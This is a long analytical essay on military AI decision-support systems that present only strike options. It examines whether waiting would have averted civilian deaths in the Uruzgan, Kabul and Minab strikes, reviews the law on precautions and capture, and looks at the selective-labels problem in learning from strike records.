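Most people who use a decision aid are choosing for themselves. A man with prostate cancer who chooses monitoring takes the risk that the cancer spreads and gets the benefit of avoiding surgery. Some of Cochrane's participants were deciding for a child or a relative, but they were supposed to act in that person's interest. The driver of the pickup has not asked the officer to decide for him and can't tell her what he is carrying. If she waits, the risk may fall on people in a town the rockets could reach, who have no say either.

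In medicine, a good decision is one that fits the patient's own values. This is a poor test for strikes, because the person choosing is not the person whose life is at stake. If evaluators asked only whether a strike fitted the officer's values, the driver's life would count only as much as the officer cared about it.

Patients usually have days or weeks to decide. The bowel cancer video alone lasted 35 minutes, and using an aid during a consultation added an average of one and a half minutes, which is all the time the officer has. A man on monitoring can also ask for surgery later, although his cancer may have spread by then. The officer can't undo a strike. If she waits, she may still be able to strike later, but the pickup may drive into a crowded market or out of sight.

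A doctor can give figures for each option because researchers have followed thousands of patients who took it. Nobody has randomly assigned suspicious vehicles to a strike or to longer observation, so "keep watching" would appear on the officer's screen without comparable figures.

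## Would longer observation have averted mistaken strikes?

No trial has tested longer observation, so much of the evidence on it comes from strikes that killed the wrong people. Some investigation files record, almost minute by minute, what observers saw and how long they waited.

Soldiers use the term "tactical patience" for holding fire to observe longer when the threat allows it, as when an officer keeps a drone over the warehouse until daylight. Troops already under fire rarely have that choice.

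In Afghanistan, restraint of this kind became command policy after a run of air strikes that killed civilians. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the American and NATO forces, issued a tactical directive in July 2009, two months after American bombs killed dozens of villagers at Granai. It told leaders to limit air strikes on houses and to weigh what each strike would gain against the harm that civilian deaths did to the campaign. Troops could still call in aircraft to defend themselves if no other option would counter the threat. (The published version omits the list of other options, for security reasons.)

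His successor, General David Petraeus, revised the directive in August 2010. Commanders had to determine that no civilians were present before approving a strike, with exceptions for the safety of troops, and subordinates needed his approval to add restrictions. A 2012 U.S. Army manual on civilian casualties extended the idea of tactical patience beyond Afghanistan.

### Did restraint cost the mission?

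The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 359 civilian deaths to air attacks by international and Afghan government forces in 2009, and 171 in 2010. American troop numbers roughly tripled between early 2009 and late 2010, so a decline in fighting doesn't explain the drop. But the directives also ruled out many strikes on houses, and training changed, so we can't tell from these figures how many lives longer observation saved.

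*Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, a study for the US military, drew on data from the war and on interviews in Afghanistan and Qatar in the spring of 2010. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA who worked on the study and continued researching the question for years, found that many deaths came from misidentification, in which troops attack civilians they mistake for fighters. Longer observation could plausibly help in such cases, but it helps less when a bomb aimed at a real fighter kills the neighbours. Lewis also concluded that forces in Afghanistan had reduced civilian casualties without any apparent harm to the mission or their own safety.

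Luke Condra and colleagues (2010) estimated that in an average Afghan district, preventing one typical incident, with two civilian casualties, would mean about six fewer clashes with insurgents over the next six weeks. A commander who lets a doubtful target go may therefore face fewer clashes later. This is decent evidence for a counterinsurgency, where the population's attitude matters a great deal, but much weaker evidence for a war between states. The estimate is also an average, so it would not reveal a case in which a commander lost one important target by waiting.

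### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them, and an AC-130 gunship found three vehicles driving towards the village. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) reconstructs what happened next, using the investigation's file, including a transcript of the drone crew's conversation.

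| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 05:00 | The team's air controller prepares to have the gunship fire in front of the vehicles to disrupt their journey. The gunship's crew asks for a Predator drone with a better camera first. |
| 05:40 | The drone crew sees a scuffle and reports the "potential use of human shields". |
| About 06:00 | The passengers stop to pray. The drone's pilot takes this as proof that they are Taliban. |
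| 08:46 | Two helicopters attack and destroy the vehicles, 21 km from the village. |
| By 08:52 | An observer reports women in the wreckage. |
| By 09:11 | Observers identify the first children. |

The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were travelling together in the dark for safety. Village elders counted 23 dead, while the American investigators counted 15 or 16.

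Before the Uruzgan strike, the commander on the ground let the situation develop for several hours, and the military credits him with "tactical patience" in U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). It blames the drone crew for inaccurate reporting and the command posts above him for failing to analyse the situation. Image analysts in Florida had reported children near the vehicles. After some argument with the drone crew, the description became "adolescents", and the air controller remarked that a twelve-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

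Holder argues that the crew spent those hours looking for what the rules of engagement required for a strike: weapons, men of fighting age and movement they could describe as an attack. They described the vehicles' westward drive, away from the village, as "flanking". If he is right, another hour of the same watching might only have added to the case for attacking. He acknowledges that he studied a single incident and can't say how common this is, although the investigators' lack of surprise at much of the crew's behaviour suggests that it wasn't unusual.

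Still, the vehicles had been driving west for almost three hours and were no immediate danger to the team. If the commander had decided at six that a force planning to attack would turn back by seven, he would have had reason to doubt the threat long before the helicopters fired. With daylight and another stop, observers might also have noticed the women, whom they recognised within minutes once the survivors were in the open.

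By waiting, the team also lost the chance to fire warning shots. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* records that at 05:31 the gunship's commander warned that he was almost out of fuel and could stay five more minutes at most without an order to fire. The aircraft left soon afterwards without firing in front of the vehicles. Warning shots could have gone wrong in the dark, but they might also have made frightened travellers turn round. The team therefore had to choose between observing for longer and giving a warning, and an interface that offered both would have had to show that the warning would soon be unavailable.

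McChrystal's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, but concluded that the strike went against the intent of the 2009 directive. McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. He approved harder training exercises, standard terminology, and a travelling team to train command posts, and he asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew.

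### Kabul, August 2021

Observers in Kabul had even longer to watch their target. On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, a suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. Intelligence then pointed to another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of 29 August, observers saw a white Corolla stop near a building they connected with the Islamic State's Afghan branch, and drones followed it for about eight hours.

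The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He drove colleagues around the city and loaded containers that observers took for explosives. *New York Times* reporters later used security-camera footage and interviews to show that he had probably been filling the containers with water to take home. Shortly before five in the afternoon, he pulled into his family's courtyard, and a Hellfire missile destroyed the car. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children (Crootof 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*).

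The officers had few alternatives. American troops had withdrawn to the airport, so nobody could easily send a patrol to stop the car, and a real bomb might have reached a crowded gate within minutes. They scanned the courtyard before firing, and officials told the *New York Times* that the operator had seen only one man greeting the driver.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed a combination of execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He told reporters a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though only to someone looking for one. He also thought the original warning might have been sound and that staff had connected it to the wrong house.

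With a few more minutes, the observers would probably have seen the children, since relatives said that several had run out to meet the car. But they had watched for eight hours without recognizing that Ahmadi was an aid worker, and they might not have recognized it after another eight. A short wait could have saved the family that afternoon while leaving the officers convinced that he had a bomb and ready to strike him on the road.

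Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how staff check for civilians beforehand. To counter the bias, he suggested a red team, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. A red team addresses the mistake about Ahmadi better than a "wait" button would, because it gives somebody a reason to ask what an innocent driver's day would look like.

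### Minab, February 2026

Two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and its grounds on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that commercial satellite images from 2017 showed walls separating the school from the base, and that images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in an intelligence system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, and the school was still in the targeting process on the day of the strike. The strike didn't result from a misread video.

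The missing option was to recheck an old record, which might have taken minutes because the evidence was years old and, as Military Times notes from a Reuters investigation, the school had its own website. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets carried alerts that some information needed rechecking, and that commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. CNN also reported that analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets before fixed sites such as this one. If CNN's sources are right, alerting officers to the need for a recheck was not enough to make it happen.

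AI's role is less clear. Gizmodo reported that anonymous officials had early on told the *New York Times* that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and suggested human error. Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators had found too much reliance on AI. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the Maven Smart System to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. With Maven, they did in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier campaigns. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

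Nobody has produced evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the company later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. So software can offer this kind of check, but the staff had wrongly assumed that one was already in place.

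These accounts rely on anonymous officials because the Pentagon has not published its findings. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it until after the elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Sources also differ on the death toll. Bloomberg gives more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, while Iranian state media give 168 children and 14 teachers.

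### The civilian-harm plan and its decline

The Kabul strike was one of several that pushed the Pentagon to change its procedures. In August 2022 it published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. The plan created a steering committee, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise commanders, and specialist jobs at the military's regional commands. It also called for red teams, which the military defines as an independent capability "to fully explore alternatives in plans and operations". Zee News says that civilian-harm teams map where civilians are and develop lower-risk alternatives to proposed strikes. These were the people most likely to suggest options that a strike-only list left out.

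The Pentagon's inspector general (Department of War Inspector General, 2026) reported on 13 May that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's objectives and partly completed four by February 2025. No objective was fully complete by the deadline. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but staff left, and the Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and a database of civilian harm. The steering committee did not meet after December 2024.

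The inspector general warned that the department might not comply with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The Under Secretary of War for Policy rejected the call for a plan to ensure compliance, and the Joint Staff disputed several findings without supplying new evidence. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash".

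CNN's sources said that Central Command's civilian-harm unit had shrunk from ten people to one before the war, and Bloomberg's said that nobody from such a team had reviewed the Minab site. A full team might still have missed the error. Ten people reviewing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, which at 20 minutes a target is more than 33 hours of work per person. They would have needed to start well before the order to attack, or to identify the oldest records from the alerts that commanders set aside.

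### When waiting lost the target

Osama bin Laden is the standard example of the danger of waiting. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) describes three occasions on which American officials considered firing cruise missiles at him and held back.

In December 1998, informants placed Osama bin Laden in a house in Kandahar for the night. A CIA officer in the region urged a strike because there might not be another chance, but senior officials doubted the intelligence, feared killing civilians and held off. Bin Laden left his room unexpectedly. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the missiles would have missed him, so the officials' caution "appears to have been vindicated".

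In February 1999 Osama bin Laden was at a hunting camp in the Afghan desert, near visitors from the United Arab Emirates. Officials hesitated to strike for fear of killing an Emirati prince, and bin Laden moved on. In May 1999 CIA sources followed his movements around Kandahar for five days and nights, which the 9/11 Commission called probably the best opportunity to strike him before the attacks of September 2001. Some officials later recalled doubts about the sources and concerns about civilian deaths, and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that month had made everyone wary of intelligence errors. Policymakers did not actively consider another missile strike on him before the attacks.

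The 9/11 Commission's account shows the risk of waiting when nobody could keep bin Laden in view, though it doesn't show that killing him in 1999 would have stopped the plot. The United States had no drones over Afghanistan until September 2000, so turning down a strike meant relying on informants to find him again. In Uruzgan, the drone followed the vehicles for almost four hours. A commander with a drone overhead loses much less by waiting, at least while the weather holds and the fuel lasts.

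Other losses came from unintended delays. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Matthew Fecteau, an American officer, recalls that in the 1991 Gulf War Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before American forces could strike them. He counts faster analysis among AI's main benefits. That's a good argument for finding launchers sooner, and ten minutes saved in the search could give a commander ten more minutes to check what the analysts found.

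Restraint can also get soldiers killed. In September 2009, insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers at Ganjgal in eastern Afghanistan, and a command post failed to send the artillery and air support they asked for. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later. A reporter who was there wrote that commanders had cited the new rules on civilian casualties, while Army investigators blamed poor leadership at the command post. The rules allowed support in self-defence, but staff afraid of breaking rules may apply them more strictly than intended.

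### Waits that leave no file

Armed forces investigate strikes that kill civilians. They have much less reason to investigate cases where a commander held fire and nothing happened afterwards, so the files on Uruzgan and Kabul can't show how often waiting works.

In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, encountered two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Military Times reports that he saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison's decision became public because a congressional hearing on military AI opened with the story in September 2026. Nobody knows how many similar decisions there have been.

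Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force carries out 200 strikes. Ten kill people whom observers had mistaken for fighters, and investigators find that another half hour of observation would have exposed the mistake in eight of them. These findings support waiting half an hour, but they don't show how many of the real targets hit in the other 190 strikes would have driven away in that time. It could be two or sixty, and nobody has checked.

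Hindsight adds to the problem, because an investigator who knows there were children in the courtyard will find the child in the video more easily than the operator did.

Holder recommends that armed forces release transcripts and footage of ordinary strikes as well as disasters, to show how crews normally reason. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the same congressional hearing that the Pentagon should collect data on whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly across thousands of strikes. Both proposals would supply some of the missing information, but neither covers decisions not to strike. The database that the Army stopped funding wouldn't have covered them either, because it was meant to standardise reports of civilian harm and Ellison would have had nothing to enter.

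## Does the law require less harmful alternatives to be considered?

Investigators found no breach of the law of war in Uruzgan or Kabul, although both strikes killed only civilians. The law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, mostly regulates how armed forces attack. Few of its rules require an officer to consider alternatives to attacking. Outside armed conflict, the rules on killing are much stricter, and someone who can make an arrest usually has to try. So the legality of a strike-only list depends partly on which body of law applies.

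### The duties in Article 57

The main text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but both accept that customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined a treaty, requires precautions before an attack. The article's first duty covers all military operations, while its other duties apply only to attacks, which the protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary".

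| Duty | Words in Article 57 | What it could mean at the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Care in all operations | "constant care shall be taken" | Route a patrol away from a crowded market |
| Verification | "do everything feasible to verify" | Keep the drone there until someone can see what is in the crates |
| Weapon and tactics | "all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods" | Use a smaller missile, or strike when the street is empty |
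| Excessive harm | "refrain from deciding to launch any attack" that would cause it | Drop the strike |
| New facts | an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" | Call off the aircraft if it becomes clear that the crates hold fish |
| Warning | "effective advance warning", if circumstances permit | Telephone the neighbours |
| Choice of target | the objective with "the least danger to civilian lives" | Hit the lorry on the empty coast road, not the pickup, if the advantage is similar |

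A strike-only list can help with the last of these because it puts several objectives side by side. If it also showed the expected danger to civilians, the officer could see that hitting the lorry would endanger them less than hitting the pickup. But in 1991 the United States told the ICRC that an attacker need follow this rule only as far as the mission and an acceptable level of risk allow. The rule also applies only when there are at least two military objectives to choose between, and attacking nothing doesn't count as one.

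The duty to refrain from excessive attacks comes closest to a rule about not striking. Suppose officers expect a strike on the warehouse to destroy forty rockets and kill two neighbours. They have to weigh those deaths against the value of destroying the rockets, and many commanders would conclude that two deaths aren't excessive. A checkpoint on the coast road might stop the same rockets without killing anyone, but the usual test leaves it out because it compares a strike's harm only with that strike's own advantage. Armed forces don't generally read the rule as a comparison between plans, though an economist would reasonably object that the strike's real advantage is only what it achieves beyond the next best plan, which here is close to nothing.

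The duty on means and methods looks more promising because it aims to avoid civilian harm altogether where possible, but it covers only means and methods of attack. A raid on the warehouse is an attack, so a commander who compares a bomb with a raid is choosing a method of attack. Stopping a lorry at a checkpoint without violence is not an attack. Read literally, the duty can require an officer to consider an armed raid but not a roadblock that would harm nobody. Those who dislike that result can turn to the duty of "constant care", which covers all operations, though lawyers disagree about how much it adds.

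The article more strongly supports waiting, because the timing of an attack is part of its method. If the pickup will be alone on an empty road at six, and the drone is unlikely to lose it, the officer should wait. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, including military ones, and other governments have said much the same. Under that definition, the officer must wait when doing so protects civilians and gives up almost nothing. There is no agreement on how large a risk of losing the pickup she must accept to spare two neighbours.

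Longer observation is also the ordinary way to verify a target. The committee that examined the Grdelica bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal said the duty to verify is high but not absolute, and left commanders and aircrews some discretion over which sensors to use. If doubt remains about whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires attackers to treat him as one. So if the officer can't tell what is in the crates and the drone can stay, "keep watching" is close to a legal requirement. Once she is sure that they hold rockets, she no longer needs to watch in order to verify the target.

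### Must soldiers capture when they can?

Article 57 protects civilians. If the driver of the pickup is a fighter, the article does not require the officer to consider arresting him. Lawyers have argued for years over whether any other rule does.

The argument grew out of guidance that the ICRC published in 2009 on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Section IX also stated that force against people whom soldiers may lawfully attack "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". The ICRC gave the example of an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and radios targeting information to an attacking air force. If the side under attack firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to capture him without extra risk, and in the ICRC's view they should then not kill him. The ICRC expected the restriction to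 matter little in large battles.

W. Hays Parks, a retired Marine and Pentagon lawyer who had taken part in the ICRC's expert meetings, replied in 2010 with an article whose title included the words "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". He argued that experts had objected to the section, that no treaty contained such a rule, and that it imposed police standards on soldiers. Geoffrey Corn and three colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2013. They argued that soldiers attack an enemy as a member of a hostile force, both to stop him and to break that force's will, and that capturing him may not have the same effect on the others. They added that an enemy who wants to live can surrender, and that a soldier who has to look for the least harmful method may be killed because he hesitates.

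In the same year, Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, defended a limited duty to capture rather than kill. He used the drafting history of the 1977 protocol to argue that its bans on superfluous injury and on attacking people who can no longer fight also forbid plainly needless killing. His duty applies only in narrow conditions, roughly when troops could obviously capture the person without putting themselves at greater risk. Michael Schmitt, another specialist in the law of war, replied that no such general rule exists. He accepted, however, that soldiers may have a defenceless enemy in their power before they lay hands on him, and that the existing text would then protect him. They disagree more about the rule than about the cases most people would find shocking.

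Few military manuals contain anything like section IX, which seriously weakens the claim that states have accepted it as law. Goodman's narrower duty is less vulnerable to that objection because it relies on treaty text, but it would rarely help someone like the driver of the pickup. Men who load rockets at night are probably armed, and the patrol would run a real risk in stopping them, so even on Goodman's view the officer could lawfully ignore the option of using the patrol.

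The strongest judicial statement in favour of capture comes from Israel's Supreme Court, which ruled in December 2006 on the army's policy of killing selected members of armed groups. The court treated these men as civilians who lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and held that soldiers may not attack such a person if they can use a less harmful means. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, accepted that an arrest may be impossible, may endanger soldiers too much, or may hurt more bystanders than a strike would. But he wrote that arrest and trial is "a possibility which should always be considered". Under this ruling, soldiers must consider arrest even if they end up not choosing it, and a list that offered only strikes would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

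Barak relied on the principle of proportionality in Israeli domestic law, so the ruling doesn't bind anyone else. He also noted that arrest is most practical where an army controls the territory, and Israel did not control most of Gaza in October 2023. In a 2015 report on the 2014 Gaza war, the Israeli government said its forces may attack members of organised armed groups because of their membership, and the 2006 conditions don't obviously apply to such members. The court's demand for thorough identity checks is harder to set aside. It would be hard to reconcile with the 20-second reviews that one officer described to Abraham, if his account is right.

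### Where killing is the last resort

In police work, by contrast, the European Convention on Human Rights allows lethal force only when it is "no more than absolutely necessary" to protect someone from violence or for a few other purposes. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights applied that test to the planning of an operation as well as to the shootings themselves.

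In March 1988 British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had a car bomb and could set it off by remote control. All three were unarmed, and their car contained no bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, and did not blame them. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, because the authorities had chosen not to stop the suspects at the border and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

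By the time the soldiers met the suspects, arrest had become very hard to choose, and the court held the state responsible for that. If the court applied the same reasoning to the officer's screen, it would ask who removed the other options and when. No court regularly reviews operations this way under the law of war.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses the contrast to argue against weapons that choose human targets by themselves. It warns that police forces may acquire them too, and would then have difficulty obeying a rule that allows force only "as a measure of last resort". A strike-only list has the same defect when police use it, because it cannot present killing as the last resort without also listing arrest.

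American attacks on boats show how much can depend on which of these two bodies of law applies. On 2 September 2025 the United States attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean and said it had killed eleven drug smugglers. More strikes followed there and in the eastern Pacific, and by the end of the year they had killed more than 100 people. The Trump administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said the attacks violated human rights law and called for them to stop.

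If the administration is right and the crew belong to an armed group fighting the United States, the view that Parks and Corn defend allows the navy to sink the boat without considering whether to board it. If there is an armed conflict but the crew are civilians carrying cargo for money, the navy may not target them at all, whether or not boarding is possible. If there is no armed conflict, police rules apply. Sailors would have to try to stop the boat, and could shoot to kill only to protect someone from an imminent threat to life, which does not include the threat from a cargo of cocaine.

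The claim of an armed conflict looks weak. International tribunals look for an organised armed group and fighting of some intensity, and the people on the boats were not fighting anyone. The United States also denies that its main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds it outside its own territory, but customary law also bans arbitrary killing. Alternatives to the strikes existed. The US Coast Guard has stopped drug boats for decades, sometimes by shooting out their engines from a helicopter, and it continued to seize cocaine at sea during the same months. When two men survived a strike on a semi-submersible in October 2025, the navy picked them up and the government sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador.

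The attack of 2 September also involved an older rule, the ban on attacking shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. That November, the *Washington Post* reported that American forces had fired again and killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreck. Officials defended the second strike as an attempt to sink what was left of the boat, and members of Congress who watched the video disagreed about what it showed. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. If the two men were shipwrecked and had stopped fighting, the debate over section IX is irrelevant to them, because every side in it accepts the ban.

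### Capture as American policy

For some years, US policy required officials to consider alternatives to lethal force, although the United States denied that the law required this. In May 2013 President Obama approved guidance for operations against terrorism suspects outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities". It made capture the preferred option and required every proposal for lethal action to include a "feasibility assessment of capture options". Officials also had to conclude that no other reasonable alternative would deal with the threat. Staff who proposed only strikes therefore had to explain why they had not included capture.

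The United States followed the preference only in part. On 5 October 2013, American commandos seized Abu Anas al-Libi, a suspect in the 1998 embassy bombings, outside his house in Tripoli. The same day, a Navy SEAL team tried to capture a commander of the armed group al-Shabaab in the Somali town of Barawe but withdrew after a firefight near civilians. The government later counted 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015, mostly before the guidance. Only a handful of captures in such places became public.

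President Trump replaced the guidance in October 2017. His rules dropped the requirement that the target pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and let commanders approve strikes under a plan for each country. President Biden tightened control again in October 2022 and restored the emphasis on capture. In February 2025 CBS News reported that Trump had loosened the limits again, widening the range of people commanders could target. The administration doesn't seem to have published the current rules, so outsiders can't tell whether a proposal to kill still has to include an assessment of capture. A court couldn't easily enforce such a requirement either, because each of these documents was a president's instruction, which the next president could withdraw.

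### Does relying on a strike-only list break the law?

No court seems to have ruled on this. Legal writing on decision support has mostly dealt with whether the software picks the right targets and whether people check them, but some also covers missing alternatives.

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) reject the idea that these systems are harmless because a human makes the final decision. Using Israel's reported systems as their case, they argue that the software now identifies, selects and nominates targets, and so may constrain or exclude human judgment at steps where the law expects it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) leave open how far a user may rely on such a system to meet her legal duties, and worry that she may become a "passive approver"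 of its recommendations.

In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Jessica Dorsey fears that software will turn a legal judgement into arithmetic. One of her examples is the casualty cutoff, a fixed number of expected civilian deaths that affects how a proposed strike is assessed. Suppose the cutoff is five and the system proposes a bomb that would probably kill four neighbours. The proposal passes, even though a smaller missile, which the system doesn't show, would destroy the pickup just as reliably and probably kill one. The cutoff tests only whether the expected harm is below a limit, while Article 57 requires the attacker to minimise it. An officer who had the smaller missile and never considered it has probably failed to take a feasible precaution, even though the strike passed every check on her screen.

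The law covers ways of attacking more carefully and ways of checking the target much better than it covers ways of not attacking. If the screen leaves out a later hour, when the neighbours will be away, the officer is in much the same legal trouble as if it leaves out the missile. The same is true if it leaves out more observation when she isn't sure who is in the pickup, or a warning that she had time to give. If it leaves out the patrol, she has probably broken no rule, unless she is in Israel and the 2006 judgment applies, or there is no armed conflict.

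Armed forces can also fairly point out that Article 57 doesn't specify what a targeting screen must show. If a lawyer and a weapons specialist compared the missiles an hour earlier, and a planner chose the time of day, the duty is met even if the officer's screen shows only one strike, provided nothing has changed since. A breach occurs when nobody in the chain considered a feasible precaution, not merely because the officer relied on a strike-only list. That may happen often with a fast system that sends detections straight to the screen.

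It would be hard to prove that a particular officer broke the law by failing to consider a less harmful alternative. Lawyers judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A lenient judge would accept that the system's list was the information she had, while a stricter one would expect her to know the limits of her equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (2025), Trabucco and Larsen recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard the law sets for them. If that information included a warning that the system proposes only air attacks, an officer could hardly claim later that she thought the list was complete. The warning might not change her decision, though, since people are poor at filling the gaps in a list even when they know it has them.

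The people who build the list of options may have a duty of their own. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and staff who choose which weapons and timings a system may propose are arguably planning every attack that follows. Britain declared on ratification that the article's duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so. On that reading, an officer whose screen has no way to call off the aircraft might escape blame, but her government would struggle to justify buying a system without that option.

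Better software could also make the duty more demanding. Finding out where the patrol is, or how four missiles would affect the house next door, might take a staff half an hour by telephone, and an officer with ninety seconds can't be expected to do it. If a system can answer in two seconds, the comparison becomes feasible, and an armed force that has the system but leaves the function off has a weaker excuse for not making it. Similar reasoning already applies to drones. A unit with a drone overhead should use it to check a target, but the law doesn't require a unit without one to buy it.

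Even a proven breach might have few consequences for the people involved. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is a crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing it will cause them clearly excessive harm, but not merely to overlook a precaution. The state would still be responsible, but another government or an international court would have to press the claim, and the evidence would be in classified logs.

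### What the Review Conference decided

States could write a clearer rule, and in November 2026 they discussed the closest candidate. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026, an expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument, including a requirement for human judgement and control. Its chair presented them to delegates the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records. Austria complained at that meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes to the text, some of them fundamental.

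The five-day Review Conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel.

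The expert group can still recommend a binding protocol at the end of its two years, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and pointed out that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

Even a binding protocol might not apply to strike-only lists. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Pressing "approve" is an intervention, so on its face that definition excludes the officer's screen, even if she approves every vehicle within two seconds. Late changes may have altered the wording, but the whole negotiation is about weapons that act without a person.

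Blanchard and Bruun say governments could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or make no special arrangement and rely on existing law. They think the differences and similarities between the two kinds of system could justify any of these, and recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed. Adding decision support to the existing talks would give it a forum and a deadline, but it would also reopen a definition that took three years to agree. Relying on existing law would leave the officer with Article 57, which requires someone to check whether a smaller missile would do but doesn't require anyone to mention the patrol.

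## What can a system learn if it sees only the strikes that were made?

Whether an officer could feasibly have waited depends partly on what waiting usually achieves, and armed forces keep little evidence of that. If she attacks the pickup, somebody examines the wreckage or at least the video, but if she declines, she may never learn what it was carrying. Software that learns from this record is therefore trained on the results of strikes and little else, and staff use the same record to judge the software. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in bail hearings.

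### Defendants who never got the chance to abscond

After an arrest in New York, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues drew on the records of 758,027 people arrested there between 2008 and 2013 and trained software to predict who would fail to return to court. Judges had released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The records don't show whether the rest would have failed to appear, because they were held in jail.

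Data like these have selective labels, a problem Lakkaraju and colleagues describe in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded answer that software learns from, and here it exists only where the judge released the defendant. The released defendants aren't a random sample, and judges see things that the file leaves out. Perhaps judges release young men with long records only when a relative comes to court to vouch for them. The software would learn that such men usually return to court, and would then recommend releasing even those with no one to vouch for them.

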